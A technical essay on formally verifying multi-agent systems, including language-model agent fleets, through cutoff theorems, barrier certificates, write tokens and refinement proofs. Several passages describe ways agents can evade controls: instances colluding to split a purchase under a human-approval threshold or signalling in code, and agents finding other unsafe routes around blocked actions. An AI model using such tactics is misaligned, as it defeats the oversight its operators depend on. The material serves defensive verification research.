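If an agent never has more than a actions to choose from, m + aᵇ agents are always enough. The aᵇ extra agents start as one group, and whenever the zero-one agent divides a group among several actions, the real agents divide as evenly as they can. Each part then has at least aᵇ⁻¹ agents after one step, and at least one after b steps. For two agents, two actions and five steps, this gives 2 + 32 = 34. So m + aᵇ is a stable cutoff for these properties, but with the abstract model, we don't need to check a fleet that large.

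### Properties of every run and of some run

To check that a property holds in *every* run, it is enough to check the abstract model. If the property holds there, it holds in every real fleet, because no fleet can do anything the abstract model can't. If it fails there, some real fleet and every larger one can reproduce the failing run, so the property has no emergence threshold.

Kouvaros and colleagues also check the real system with exactly m agents, because their first theorem covers only fleets of m + 1 or more. Their third theorem makes this check unnecessary. A fleet of m + 1 can reproduce any bad run of a fleet of m, and the abstract model can reproduce any run of the larger fleet, so checking the abstract model would also find the failure. It can still be worth checking m agents first, since that system is simpler than the abstract model and a failure there would show that the property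 doesn't hold for every fleet size. The emergence threshold they give for these properties can also be lowered from m + 1 to m, because a property of every run that holds in a larger fleet also holds in a smaller one.

Properties that need to hold on only *some* run behave the other way round. If m agents can bring something about, any larger fleet can too, so checking m agents is enough to determine whether the property holds at every size. If it fails for m agents, it may still hold for larger fleets. To find out, Kouvaros and colleagues look for the smallest fleet that simulates the abstract model for the required number of steps. If the property holds for that fleet, its size is an emergence threshold, and otherwise no fleet has the property.

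### What the guarding game tested

Kouvaros and colleagues trained the network with deep Q-learning, in which an agent plays a game repeatedly and learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Four agents played together and shared one network. The network took only an agent's health as input, had two hidden layers of four neurons each, and output the estimated values of guarding and resting.

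The first property was that agents 1 and 2 are both alive after k steps in some run. With two agents, this held for k = 2 but not for k = 3, 4 or 5. With three agents, it held for all of these, so the emergence threshold is 3 for k = 3 to 5.

This result holds because guarding uses 2 points and resting restores 1, so an agent needs two turns of rest for every turn on guard. Keeping one agent on guard at every turn therefore takes three agents. The table shows how three agents, A, B and C, can take turns.

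| Step | Guard | Health of A | Health of B | Health of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

After step 5, each agent has the same health it had after step 2, so the three agents can continue like this forever, as long as the network makes them volunteer at health 3 and 4. The method can't prove that they can continue forever, because it covers only a fixed number of steps.

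The second property was that in every run, the two or three agents it refers to are all alive after k steps. It fails after one step, because all the agents may choose to rest, and then each loses 3 health and dies.

When the solver finished, checking this on the abstract model took between 0.66 and 2,197 seconds, with the longest run for three agents and five steps. The solver timed out after an hour for three and six steps, although it finished four steps in under a minute. We can work out the missing results by hand, because expired agents stay expired, so a property that fails after one step also fails after three or six. For the first property, checking real fleets of up to five agents took at most 133 seconds, but checking six agents took more than an hour for four and five steps.

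Unlike the positive results, the negative results have little to do with what the network learned. The template starts every agent as a volunteer, so the run in which everyone rests and expires happens before the network has computed anything. Two agents also fail to survive three steps because of the costs alone.

The example also avoids the main difficulty of neural agents, because health has only five possible values. Running the network once on each value gives a complete table of its behaviour. With that table, the agent is an ordinary template with few states, and the earlier method for collective systems could check it with no limit on the number of steps. The experiment shows that the procedure works, but it does not test how well the procedure handles real-valued states.

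### Turning a network into equations

Both groups check networks by translating them into a *mixed-integer linear program*, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables have to be whole numbers. This works for networks whose neurons use the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose we know that x is between −M and M. Then y = ReLU(x) is equivalent to the following conditions, where d is either 0 or 1:

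- y ≥ x and y ≥ 0;
- y ≤ x + M(1 − d);
- y ≤ Md.

If d is 1, the first two lines force y to equal x, and x can't be negative. If d is 0, the first and last lines force y to be 0, and x can't be positive. So d records whether the neuron is on or off. To prove that a network's output never exceeds 5, we add the condition that it does exceed 5 and have a solver show that no solution exists.

Every neuron adds a variable like d, and every agent needs its own copy of the network at every step. The network in the guarding game has only eight hidden neurons, but three agents and five steps need 120 such variables, which have about 1.3 × 10³⁶ combinations. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but the worst-case solving time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Language models are much larger than any of these networks.

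Hosseini and colleagues reduce the work by first calculating a range for every neuron. If the input to a neuron can never be negative, the neuron is always on and needs no variable. These ranges are quick to calculate but can be much too wide. One of their examples has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and an output z that starts at 0 and changes at each step as follows:

new z = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + old z).

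The value of z is always 0, because x₂ − x₁ is never greater than x₁ + x₂. The first inner term is between 0 and 1 and the second is between 0 and 2, so if the two terms could vary independently, z could grow by 1 at each step and reach 3 after three steps. The ranges allow this because they leave out the relation between the terms. The exact equations include that relation, so the method uses them whenever the ranges are inconclusive.

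The method was tested on a simulated lunar lander whose network had two layers of 32 neurons and a memory of earlier observations. For questions about the lander's angle after ten steps, it took between 396 and 553 seconds, about a quarter of the time the best earlier method needed. An even older method reached the 10,000-second time limit on every question that covered more than five steps.

Although the problem is undecidable in general, Hosseini and colleagues can also prove some properties for runs of any length by searching for an inductive invariant. They proved that a network with two layers of 16 neurons can balance a pole on a cart indefinitely, and each check took less than 12 seconds. For a network with a single layer of 32 neurons, two of the four checks ran out of time, so the number of neurons alone doesn't determine how long the checks take. These proofs apply to a simplified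 model of the physics, because the equations have to be piecewise linear.

The multi-agent experiments used a task in which two or four agents have to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, up to the maximum of nine tested. Each check covered only one number of agents, so the results don't show whether a guarantee would hold for five.

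### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Another option is *distillation*, which means training a model with readable rules to imitate the network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) did this in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* for simulated drones that must capture three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. The drones coordinate by sending each other one of 128 possible messages, whose meanings emerge during training.

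Farooq and Iqbal trained a decision tree for each drone. A decision tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a target is within a certain distance. With five drones, each tree had about 1,800 questions and chose the same action as the network in 97.9 percent of test situations. They translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. The model satisfied 16 of 18 properties. The chance of any collision in a 200-step episode was 0.3 percent, below their limit of 1 percent.

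That result is about the trees, and the drones fly with the networks. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the networks' collision probability is at most the trees' probability plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. Here this gives

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2,

which is useless as a bound on a probability, as they point out. To guarantee less than 1 percent in this way, a tree could disagree with its network in at most 3.5 out of 100,000 decisions. The evidence for the networks therefore comes from simulation. In 10,000 simulated episodes, the networks had a collision rate of 0.2 percent.

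An operator could close this gap by using the trees instead of the networks to control the drones. Performance might drop only slightly, since the drones captured all three targets in 43.8 percent of episodes with the trees in the model, compared with 48.2 percent with the networks in simulation.

The model would still be approximate. To keep it small, Farooq and Iqbal model two drones at a time, replace the others with statistics from recorded episodes, and add up the collision probabilities for all pairs. For seven drones, which form 21 pairs, the total is 0.41 percent. They estimate that each pair's probability could be off by 0.08 percentage points, or 1.68 points for all pairs. The total could therefore be as high as 2.09 percent, more than twice the 1 percent limit, although they write that it would still be well below 1 percent.

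They checked teams of three, five and seven drones separately, which took 18 minutes, 52 minutes and almost four hours, and the method does not extend the results to larger teams. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so at 0.03 percent per pair the total would be 1.35 percent, which is above the limit. The trees also imitate the networks least well in crowded areas. A drone had at least three others within communication range in 68 percent of the disagreements, and this would happen more often with more drones on the same grid.

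### One safety certificate for any number of drones

The zero-one agent doesn't help with collisions, because an extra drone can't copy another without flying into it. But a drone only has to react to others nearby, and only a limited number can fit there, so there is another reason to expect a result that holds for any number of drones.

Researchers in control theory prove safety with *barrier certificates*. A barrier certificate assigns a number to every state so that the starting states and the unsafe states are on opposite sides of zero, and no step can cross from the starting side to the unsafe side. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes this as an inductive proof. It is the same idea as the inductive invariant for the lock, applied to real-valued states. The function that assigns the numbers can itself be a neural network, trained together with the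 controller.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, prove that a single function can certify a fleet of any size. The function takes the state of one drone and its neighbours within sensing range and returns a number, which we can call the drone's margin. The theorem has three main conditions:

- If every drone's margin is at least 0, no drone is in a collision.
- The controller never lets a margin fall below 0.
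- A neighbour at the edge of the sensing range has no effect on the margin.

If these conditions hold and every margin is at least 0 at the start, no drone ever collides, whether there are 8 or 8,000. The last condition matters because drones move in and out of each other's range, and without it a margin could jump below 0 when a new neighbour appeared.

The geometry limits how many drones the conditions can involve at once. In the simulations, a drone has a radius of 0.05 and can sense others up to 0.5 away. Its margin depends on how its neighbours move, and their moves depend on their own neighbours, so only drones within a distance of 1 can affect the margin. In two dimensions, at most (1.05 / 0.05)² = 441 drones fit in that area without overlapping. Checking the conditions for groups of up to 441 drones would therefore cover fleets of every size, much like a cutoff.

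Zhang and colleagues didn't do this check. They trained the function on simulations with 8 drones, penalizing it whenever a sampled state violated the conditions. This makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out in unsampled states, so they call the learned function a *candidate*. The theorem covers any number of drones if the function is valid, but they haven't proved that it is. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) restates the theorem for any swarm size, again assuming the function is valid.

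They also tested the trained controller with up to 1,024 agents. In two of the settings, with 128 obstacles, more than 98 percent of the agents reached their goals without colliding. For 1,024 agents, that leaves up to about 20 that collided or never arrived. In the hardest settings, which had more realistic flight dynamics, the success rate was lower, though still above 55 percent. These results are good for a controller trained with 8 agents, and much better than the earlier version's. But they are measurements at particular numbers of agents, whereas a valid certificate would rule out every collision from the permitted starting positions.

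Learned certificates generally have this gap, according to *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025). The paper presents an algorithm that can certify a network with a single hidden layer as a barrier function. The algorithm may fail to find a certificate, but any certificate it returns is correct.

In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) verify learned certificates for several agents. They train a controller and its certificates, use a neural network verification program to search for states that violate the certificates' conditions, add those states to the training data, and repeat until the program finds no more. One of their examples is a platoon of self-driving vehicles that follow a leader at a safe distance. The procedure took about 37 minutes for three vehicles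 and two hours for six, but did not finish within the time limit for 30 or 300.

Zhou and colleagues reuse the controller and certificates for three vehicles in platoons of 30 and 300. To justify this, they prove that certificates carry over from a verified system to a new one if each agent in the new system corresponds to a *different* agent in the verified system, with the same dynamics and neighbours. A platoon of 30 can't meet this condition, because the verified system has only three vehicles. As written, the theorem carries certificates from a large system to a smaller one inside it, so it doesn't justify going from three vehicles to 30 or 300.

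The guarantee covers only three vehicles until someone proves it for larger platoons, which may also be safe. If each vehicle reacts only to a few others, many vehicles in a long platoon could correspond to the same vehicle in the short one. A proof would have to allow for this and deal with the ends of the platoon. To prove that the vehicles settle into their intended positions, it would also have to show that a matrix with one row per vehicle keeps a certain property as vehicles are added.

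### What remains valid after retraining

Retraining changes a network's weights, so a proof about the old network doesn't apply to the new one. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) states the conditions a barrier certificate must meet for a system with a particular network as its controller. Changing the controller changes the steps the system can take, and a new step may cross the barrier, in which case the certificate no longer works. After retraining, Zhou and colleagues would have to repeat their check, and Farooq and Iqbal would need new trees, a new model and new simulations.

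The theorems about the zero-one agent still hold after retraining because they apply to any weights. Only the check of the abstract model has to be repeated, but its result can change even if the network changes very little. Suppose that after retraining, agents in the guarding game no longer volunteer at health 3, except at the start, where the template makes them volunteer. This changes one of the network's five possible results. In the table above, nobody has more than 3 health after step 3, so nobody volunteers in step 4 and all three agents expire. No other way of taking turns lets three agents survive four steps. Four agents can still do it, so the emergence threshold rises from 3 to 4. An operator who relied on the old result and ran three agents would lose all of them.

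All these methods also assume that retraining gives every instance the same new weights. If each instance of the configuration agent kept learning from the tickets it handled, the instances would soon have different networks. An extra instance could then no longer copy another one exactly, which would invalidate the proof that a larger fleet can do everything a smaller one can.

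## Language-model agents treated as arbitrary choosers inside verified software

The proofs about small neural networks either analysed the network's weights or needed every instance to run the same network. Neither approach works for the configuration fleet, because a language model is far too large to turn into equations that a solver can handle, and instances that start as copies soon have different tickets, notes and messages to work from. A proof about such a fleet therefore cannot assume anything about how the model makes its choices.

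### Why a language model can't be the template

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The text it has available at a given moment is its *context*, and the context determines how likely each possible next token is. If the model itself were the agent template, every possible context would be a state. With 100,000 different tokens and room for a million of them, the number of full contexts is

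(10⁵)^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000,

which is a 1 followed by five million zeros.

A cutoff that grows with the number of states is useless at this scale. Jacobs and Sakr's cutoff for many liveness properties is the number of states plus a few more, so it would require checking a fleet of about 10^5,000,000 instances. A cutoff that doesn't depend on the template's size doesn't help either, because even a cutoff of 3 means checking three instances with about 10^15,000,000 joint states. Many contexts probably lead to the same behaviour, so a much smaller template might exist, but no one knows how to work out which contexts are equivalent.

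Free-text messages cause a different problem. The deletion argument for the lock removed an instance D and had the others repeat their own steps. Suppose D had posted "the database is back up, go ahead" in a shared channel. Deleting D also removes that message from the other instances' contexts, so they may no longer take the same steps.

Replacing D with a stand-in doesn't always help, because messages can depend on names and numbers. "Instance 17 is in charge, everyone else stop" singles out one instance. An instance can also ask all the others to reply and act only if it gets exactly twelve replies, so adding one instance can change what happens. Many cutoff proofs also assume that swapping two instances makes no difference, but a language model may respond differently to "instance 17" than to "instance 18", as it may to any change in its text. Suzuki showed that one freely chosen bit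 on a token is enough to make verification undecidable, and a message can carry far more than one bit.

### Letting the model choose any permitted action

The solution is to leave the model out of the description. If agents in the configuration fleet can affect the file only by sending requests to the orchestration software, the proof can let every instance make any request that the software accepts, at any time. We can call such an instance an *arbitrary chooser*. If the software keeps a safety property true for arbitrary choosers, the property also holds for real agents, because an arbitrary chooser can make any request that a real agent can.

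If agents are treated as arbitrary choosers, the model can omit the messages between instances. An instance that stops after reading "everyone else stop" could also have stopped without reading it, so omitting the messages rules out none of the possible actions. The model also omits names and counts, and keeps only what the software records about each agent, such as whether it is idle, waiting or editing.

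This is the three-state template from the first section, which described an arbitrary chooser because it allowed an idle instance to start waiting "at any time". The cutoff of 2 for the lock therefore applies to language-model agents too, as long as the software enforces the lock rather than just asking agents to respect it.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a general theorem of this kind for a single agent. It uses the program verifier Dafny and represents the language model as a procedure with no code inside, so the proof can rely only on the type of action the procedure returns. Dafny must therefore prove the property for every action of that type.

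The theorem compares the orchestration program with a specification, which is a simpler machine whose effects on the outside world are all safe. It has three conditions:

- The program and the specification start in matching states.
- Whatever action the model chooses, the specification can match the program's step with a step for the same action.
- If the specification's step is safe, so is the program's.

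By induction, every effect of the program is then safe. The argument resembles the size-reducing simulation in cutoff proofs, but it matches a program with its specification rather than matching a larger fleet with a smaller one.

In this theorem, the model can be any rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far. The theorem also covers random choices, because every random run is one particular sequence of actions. The result still holds after retraining or a switch to another company's model, and the instances can use different models.

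An experiment in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) shows how changing the model can expose a fault in the software. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, has a component that runs tool calls at the same time if the model requests them together. Khan gave models a task with five steps that had to happen in order, from creating a database to sending live traffic to it. GPT-4o mini requested several steps together in all 30 runs, and in 22 of them the steps took effect in the wrong order. In some runs, traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 always requested one step at a time, so it never triggered the fault.

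A company that tested only with Claude Haiku 4.5 would have found nothing wrong, but a proof for arbitrary choosers would have failed because such a chooser may request all five steps together. When Khan made the software run the calls in the order the model requested them, none of the 33 batches went wrong. The tools and their delays were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often batches go wrong in real services.

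Moon and Varshney applied their theorem to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They proved that an agent with four kinds of action reads files only inside its workspace, uses only approved tools, and never exceeds a set number of steps. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify each part of the program.

The PocketFlow proof doesn't model several agents acting at once. The rules about files and tools each concern only one instance, so they still extend to a fleet of any size if no instance can change another's workspace or list. The step limit also holds for each instance, but it doesn't limit the fleet's total. If every instance may take 50 steps, 950 instances may take 47,500. Software that all the instances share has to enforce any limit on the total.

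The value of such a proof depends on which actions the software permits. If it permits running any command, an arbitrary chooser can delete the file, and the proof can't rule that out.

### A write token for any number of instances

Suppose the configuration file is on a server that handles one request at a time. To change the file, an instance needs a *write token*, a numbered permission from the server. Such numbers already helped to reject late writes from an instance that had lost its lock. Arbitrary choosers may also invent numbers, reuse old ones or post them in a shared channel for others to try, so the server also checks which instance sent each request. It gets this information from the orchestration software, not from text the model wrote.

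The server stores the number g of the latest token and the name h of the instance that holds it. At the start, g is 0 and h is "nobody". The server then follows four rules:

- If an instance requests a token and h is "nobody", the server increases g by one, sets h to that instance and sends it token g. Otherwise it refuses.
- If a write comes from h and carries the number g, the server changes the file and logs the write under g. Otherwise it rejects the write and leaves the file as it was.
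- If h returns token g, the server sets h to "nobody".
- The server may set h to "nobody" at any time, for instance because the holder has taken too long.

A token is valid if the server would accept a write with it. The server stores only one number and one holder, so at most one token is valid at a time. The company also wants to know that edits by different instances never mix over time. For example, once the server has accepted a write under token 8, it should never accept another under token 7.

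The proof uses an inductive invariant with three parts:

1. The tokens issued so far have the numbers 1 to g, and the server has issued each number only once.
2. If h is an instance, the server issued token g to it.
3. The numbers in the log never decrease and never exceed g, and each logged write came from the instance that received the token with that number.

All three parts are true at the start, when there are no tokens and the log is empty. Issuing a token assigns it a number larger than all earlier ones and records who received it, so the first two parts stay true, and the log doesn't change. An accepted write adds g to the end of the log. No earlier number in the log is larger than g, and the write came from h, which received token g, so the third part stays true. Rejected requests change nothing. When h becomes "nobody", the second part no longer requires anything, and the other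 two don't depend on h.

No other event changes what the server stores, so the invariant stays true when instances join, leave, crash or send each other messages. The writes under each token therefore form an unbroken block in the log, and each block comes from a single instance.

The number of instances doesn't appear in this proof, so it needs no cutoff. The proof holds for three instances or four hundred, for a fleet that grows during a run, and for a fleet that never stops starting new instances.

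But exclusive access alone doesn't protect every change. Suppose instance A reads the file and its model spends thirty seconds writing a new version. Meanwhile, instance B gets a token, changes a setting and returns the token. A then gets a token and saves its version, which still contains the old setting, so B's change is lost even though only one instance had access at a time.

Khan calls it *stale generation* when an agent bases a write on data that another agent has changed in the meantime. Updates can also disappear in existing software. Khan had four agents add to the same plan at the same time on a server running Letta, a system in which agents can share a block of memory. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared.

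The server can prevent this by numbering the versions of the file. Every write must include the number of the version it started from, and the server accepts the write only if that version is still current. The check and the change happen in a single step, so this guarantee also holds for any number of instances. An instance could make up the right number, so the server can also require that the instance has fetched that version. But the server can't check whether the model used what it fetched or copied an old setting from earlier in its context.

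These checks increase token use because a model has to redo its work when the server rejects its write. In Khan's tests, checking for outdated data just before each write increased token use by about 8 percent in one workload. Locking the data from the first read onwards used up to 2.3 times as many tokens as having no protection.

Liveness is harder to prove, because an arbitrary chooser may never request a token, so no proof can show that anyone ever changes the file. But if the server queues requests instead of refusing them, and takes each token back after a time limit, every request eventually gets a token, because only finitely many requests are ahead of it. This assumes that the server keeps running, but nothing about the model.

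### Which specifications the software can guarantee

Orchestration software can enforce a rule only if it can determine from its own records whether a requested action is allowed. Moon and Varshney call such rules *boundary-enforceable*. These rules can refer to the action, its details, its direct effect and the state of the system, but not to what the agent's text means.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example in which two agents, each looking only at its own records, together spend $105,000 from a shared budget of $100,000. In Sterling's design, agents can only propose actions, and a single program that sees the whole state accepts or rejects them. Sterling proves that the system's rules, including spending limits, then hold whatever the agents propose, even if an attacker has manipulated the agents.

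For the budget, this works like the earlier repair of the race. The program checks and updates the total in a single step, so the agents can't overspend, however many there are. The program has to be conventional code, because if a second language model decides instead, the proof has to treat it as another arbitrary chooser, which may approve everything. Sterling points out that some current systems ask a language model whether a change is acceptable and then follow its answer.

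The table shows what software can guarantee for six kinds of specification, and what still depends on the model.

| Specification | What the software can guarantee | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive access | Only the token holder can change the file | Whether the change is sensible |
| Permissions | Each instance uses only the files and tools on its list | What it does with them |
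| Spending limits | The total never exceeds the budget | Whether the purchases are useful |
| Truthful reports | Each report shows which instance sent it | Whether the report is true |
| Harmless content | The file has the right format, and certain settings stay within fixed ranges | Whether a permitted change does harm |
| No collusion | Only permitted instances can exchange messages | What they agree on |

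Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested whether agents bid truthfully in a sealed-bid auction designed so that no bidder can gain by misstating what the item is worth to it. One language model bid its exact valuation in all 30 trials. Another did so in only one, though its bids were usually close. The item always went to the agent that valued it most. Software can check that the highest bid won, but not whether a bid was honest if only the agent knows what the item is worth to it.

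Writing a requirement as a formula doesn't solve this problem. *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) provides 23 templates for rules about agents, including one that forbids deceptive answers to people. Someone or something still has to decide whether each answer is deceptive, and if a language model does this, the guarantee depends on that model's judgement. By contrast, the rule that an instance must hold a lock before it writes to shared memory can be checked using only the software's own records.

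Collusion is difficult to prevent for a similar reason. Suppose any single purchase above $1,000 needs a person's approval. Two instances can use permitted messages to agree to split an $1,800 purchase into two of $900. A rule that adds up purchases from the same supplier would stop this, but the instances could then use two suppliers. Allowing only a fixed list of messages limits what instances can tell each other, but they can still use those messages as a code, in which sending "done" twice might mean "approve my next change".

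### False alarms and assumptions about the model

Arbitrary choosers can also do things that a real model would almost never do. Suppose the company wants an instance to run the tests before it makes a change live, but the software doesn't enforce this. A verifier will report a violation in which an instance skips the tests, even if the company's model has run them before each of its last 10,000 changes.

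Whether this is a false alarm depends on what the company wants to rule out. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, every token has some chance of being picked, and so does every sequence of tokens. The violation is then very unlikely but possible, so an absolute guarantee would be wrong.

The best remedy is usually to modify the software. If it blocks any change from going live without a result from the test server, the violation disappears and the proof again holds for every model. This works whenever the software can check the condition itself.

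Otherwise the proof needs an assumption about the model. Suppose two other instances have to approve every change. The software can guarantee that each live change has two approvals. To prove that no live change takes the service down, we would also have to assume that at least one of the two reviewers always spots a change that would do so. The result then holds only for models that meet this assumption, and the company has to test the assumption again after every retraining.

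*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes such an assumption for every step a model takes. It describes an agent's workflow in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and gives each step a condition that must hold before it and one that should hold after it. Lean then checks that earlier steps provide what each later step needs, so it would catch, for example, a step that reads a field no earlier step has filled in.

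The proof assumes that if a step's first condition holds, the model *can* produce a result that meets the second, not that it always will. Verification therefore shows that the workflow's instructions fit together, but a run may still go wrong. Wang and colleagues check whether the workflow makes sense when every step succeeds, whereas a proof that treats the model as an arbitrary chooser covers every way a step could fail.

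Their check was still useful. In tests of five models on 50 difficult programming problems and 100 questions about AI research papers, workflows that passed the check did 11.94 percent better on average than those that failed. After a run, their system can also look for the step that didn't meet its condition, although some of these checks rely on a language model as judge.

### Which results hold for any number of agents

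Khan models several language-model agents that share a memory, so this work is closer to the problem of a fleet than Moon and Varshney's. Each agent reads from the memory, spends some time generating an answer, and then writes. The model can show three faults besides stale generation: an agent calls a tool that no longer exists, keeps a result that depends on cancelled work, or has its actions take effect in the wrong order.

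A model checker found an example of each fault with at most two agents. Khan points out that the same faults can occur in any larger system, because the extra agents can stay idle.

Without a cutoff, finding no violation with a few agents doesn't prove that a larger number is safe. In one case, the model checker explored more than 150 million states with three agents and found no violation before its time ran out. Khan describes this as a reason for confidence, not a proof.

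To prove that certain designs prevent these faults, Khan used Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Verus checked 274 statements, some of which establish that each item in the shared memory has at most one lock holder in every reachable state. That proof is by induction over the steps of a run, and its invariant concerns an item and its holder, not the number of agents, so it appears to hold for any number of them, like the proof for the write token.

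Another of Khan's checks covers only two, three and four agents. Modern processors can carry out memory operations in a different order from the program's, which can break a badly written lock. Khan checked the lock under these conditions and found no lost updates, but leaves open whether this holds for more than four agents. The proofs for any number of agents also assume that Rust's built-in lock works correctly.

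Khan also assumes *deterministic generation*, which means that a model always produces the same output from the same input. Real models usually don't, but this doesn't undermine the results because the proofs don't use the assumption. They let agents write any value, which makes the agents arbitrary choosers in this respect.

The assumption matters only for deciding whether outdated data changed what an agent did. Khan measured this by rerunning agents with the current data. An agent that reviewed documents changed its decision in all 43 cases, while one that wrote text without relying on what it had read changed its decision in none of 100.

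Fang's AgentVerify also describes the language model as an arbitrary chooser inside a system with finitely many states. Its experiments, however, checked only recorded runs, so the results don't cover other runs of the same agent or other fleet sizes. On 15 invented scenarios, checking the complete recording afterwards was 86.67 percent accurate. A simpler method that checked each action separately was 80 percent accurate, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. AgentVerify's monitor for runs in progress was only 6.67 percent accurate, because many violations were spread over more steps than it tracked.

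*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that getting the specification right is the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language with the correct meaning only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the time. A verifier can't detect such mistakes, because it checks the software against whatever specification it is given.

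Moon and Varshney ran into this problem when they had language models write specifications. One specification included a rule about recorded actions, but the formal model never recorded the relevant ones. The rule was true because there was nothing to check, and the proof passed all their tests for bad specifications.

Even a correct rule may cover too little. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a system blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. These figures come from only one study. Dantas and colleagues also found no single method that gives reliable guarantees, catches every violation, works on large systems, captures what actions mean and lets agents do their work.

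Khan, Fang, Sterling, Moon and Varshney, and Wang and colleagues don't offer a cutoff theorem for language-model agents, and none may have been published. The existing theorems may be enough for rules that the software enforces. Once arbitrary choosers replace the models, the template has only the few states that the software records, and a cutoff applies if the software uses a form of communication that the theorem covers. For something as simple as the write token, an inductive invariant is easier. A cutoff would be more useful for complicated orchestration software, where a suitable invariant is hard to find but a model checker can still search the states of a fleet of three or four arbitrary choosers.

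## Whether the running fleet matches the model that was checked

A proof for every number of instances is about S(n), which is a model of the servers, queues and network connections that the company runs. The proof applies to the real fleet only if every run of the fleet corresponds to a run that the model allows. If the fleet can do something the model doesn't allow, the proof doesn't cover it, even at sizes that a model checker has searched completely.

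Most of the proofs so far need some or all of the four assumptions below. An assumption can hold with ten instances and fail with four hundred.

| Assumption | How growth can break it | How to check or enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| All instances share one template | Updates take longer, so old and new versions run side by side | Check the versions together and admit no others |
| Each step is *atomic*, meaning that nothing else can happen in the middle of it | More instances act while a slow step is in progress | Prove that the code follows the model |
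| Timeouts and rate limits don't depend on load | Requests wait longer in shared queues | Limit the queues, or prove safety without using time |
| Instances communicate only through modelled channels | More instances can find a new channel and use it | Enforce isolation, test it and monitor the fleet |

### Old and new versions side by side

Updating three instances takes a few minutes. If the orchestration software replaces ten instances every five minutes, updating 400 takes 200 minutes. A company that releases a new version every two hours would then start each update before the previous one had finished, and three versions would sometimes run at once.

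Replacing the language model doesn't affect proofs that treat it as an arbitrary chooser, but changing the conventional code does. Suppose the old code takes a lock, reads the file and saves its change without any further check. The new code takes no lock, but the server accepts its change only if the file is still the version it read. A fleet running only the old code never loses a change, and neither does a fleet running only the new code.

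A fleet that mixes old and new instances can lose an edit. Suppose an old instance takes the lock and reads version 5. A new instance also reads version 5 and saves version 6. The old instance then saves its own edit of version 5, overwriting the new instance's change. This failure needs only two instances, but it would not be covered by separate proofs for old and new instances, even if each proof held for any number of them.

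A model can cover a finite number of versions by letting each instance choose one at the start and then follow its rules, but each added version makes the check larger. If each version has three states and the check needs three instances of each version, there are 27 combinations of instance states with one version, 729 with two and 19,683 with three. The company also has to include any old version it might return to after a bad release. It can enforce the assumption that only these versions take part by having the server refuse requests from all others, provided the orchestration software supplies the version number and the AI model can't fake it.

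### Steps that take time

Stale generation, described in the previous section, can happen because an agent doesn't read and write data in a single atomic step. Khan notes that seconds to minutes can pass between the read and the write, and that nothing protects the data in the meantime.

Stale generation becomes more likely as the fleet grows. Suppose an instance needs 30 seconds to generate a change, and each of the others saves one change an hour at a random time. The chance that at least one of them saves during those 30 seconds is

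1 − e^(−30(n − 1)/3600),

which is about 7 percent for ten instances and 96 percent for 400. A model that treats the whole change as one atomic step is wrong at both sizes, but a short test with ten instances may not reveal it. The model should have separate steps for reading, generating and writing.

### Proving that the code follows the model

Like Moon and Varshney's theorem, a *refinement proof* matches the steps of a running program with those of a simpler machine, here the model. Whenever the program takes a step, the model has to take a matching step or stay where it is. The model's safety properties then also hold for the program.

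In the model of the lock, one step checks that the lock is free, sets it to held and starts the edit. Suppose the code reads the lock in one operation and sets it in another. The model can stay in the same state during the read, so the write has to match the whole step. But if another instance has taken the lock in between, which may happen, the model has no step that matches the write. The proof then fails at the write, the operation that contains the bug. If the code reads and sets the lock in a single indivisible operation, the proof succeeds.

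Khan completed four such proofs for three programs that control how agents share memory. The proof for the program that uses locks required 31 checked statements, and the others required 17 or 18 each. One of the programs skips its check for outdated data when an operation writes nothing, so its safety result holds only if every operation writes. When agents sorted incoming items in tests, outdated data still got through at a rate of 3 percent. Khan also reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, and verified a model of the fix.

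These proofs rely on two unproved assumptions about how the programs represent names and empty values, and on Rust's built-in lock. They don't cover liveness or what happens if part of a program crashes while holding a lock. More generally, a refinement proof covers only the code it describes. It doesn't account for a second service that has permission to edit the file, and a new release of the code may need a new proof. Unless the model includes time, the proof doesn't show that any step finishes before a deadline.

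### When delay grows with the fleet

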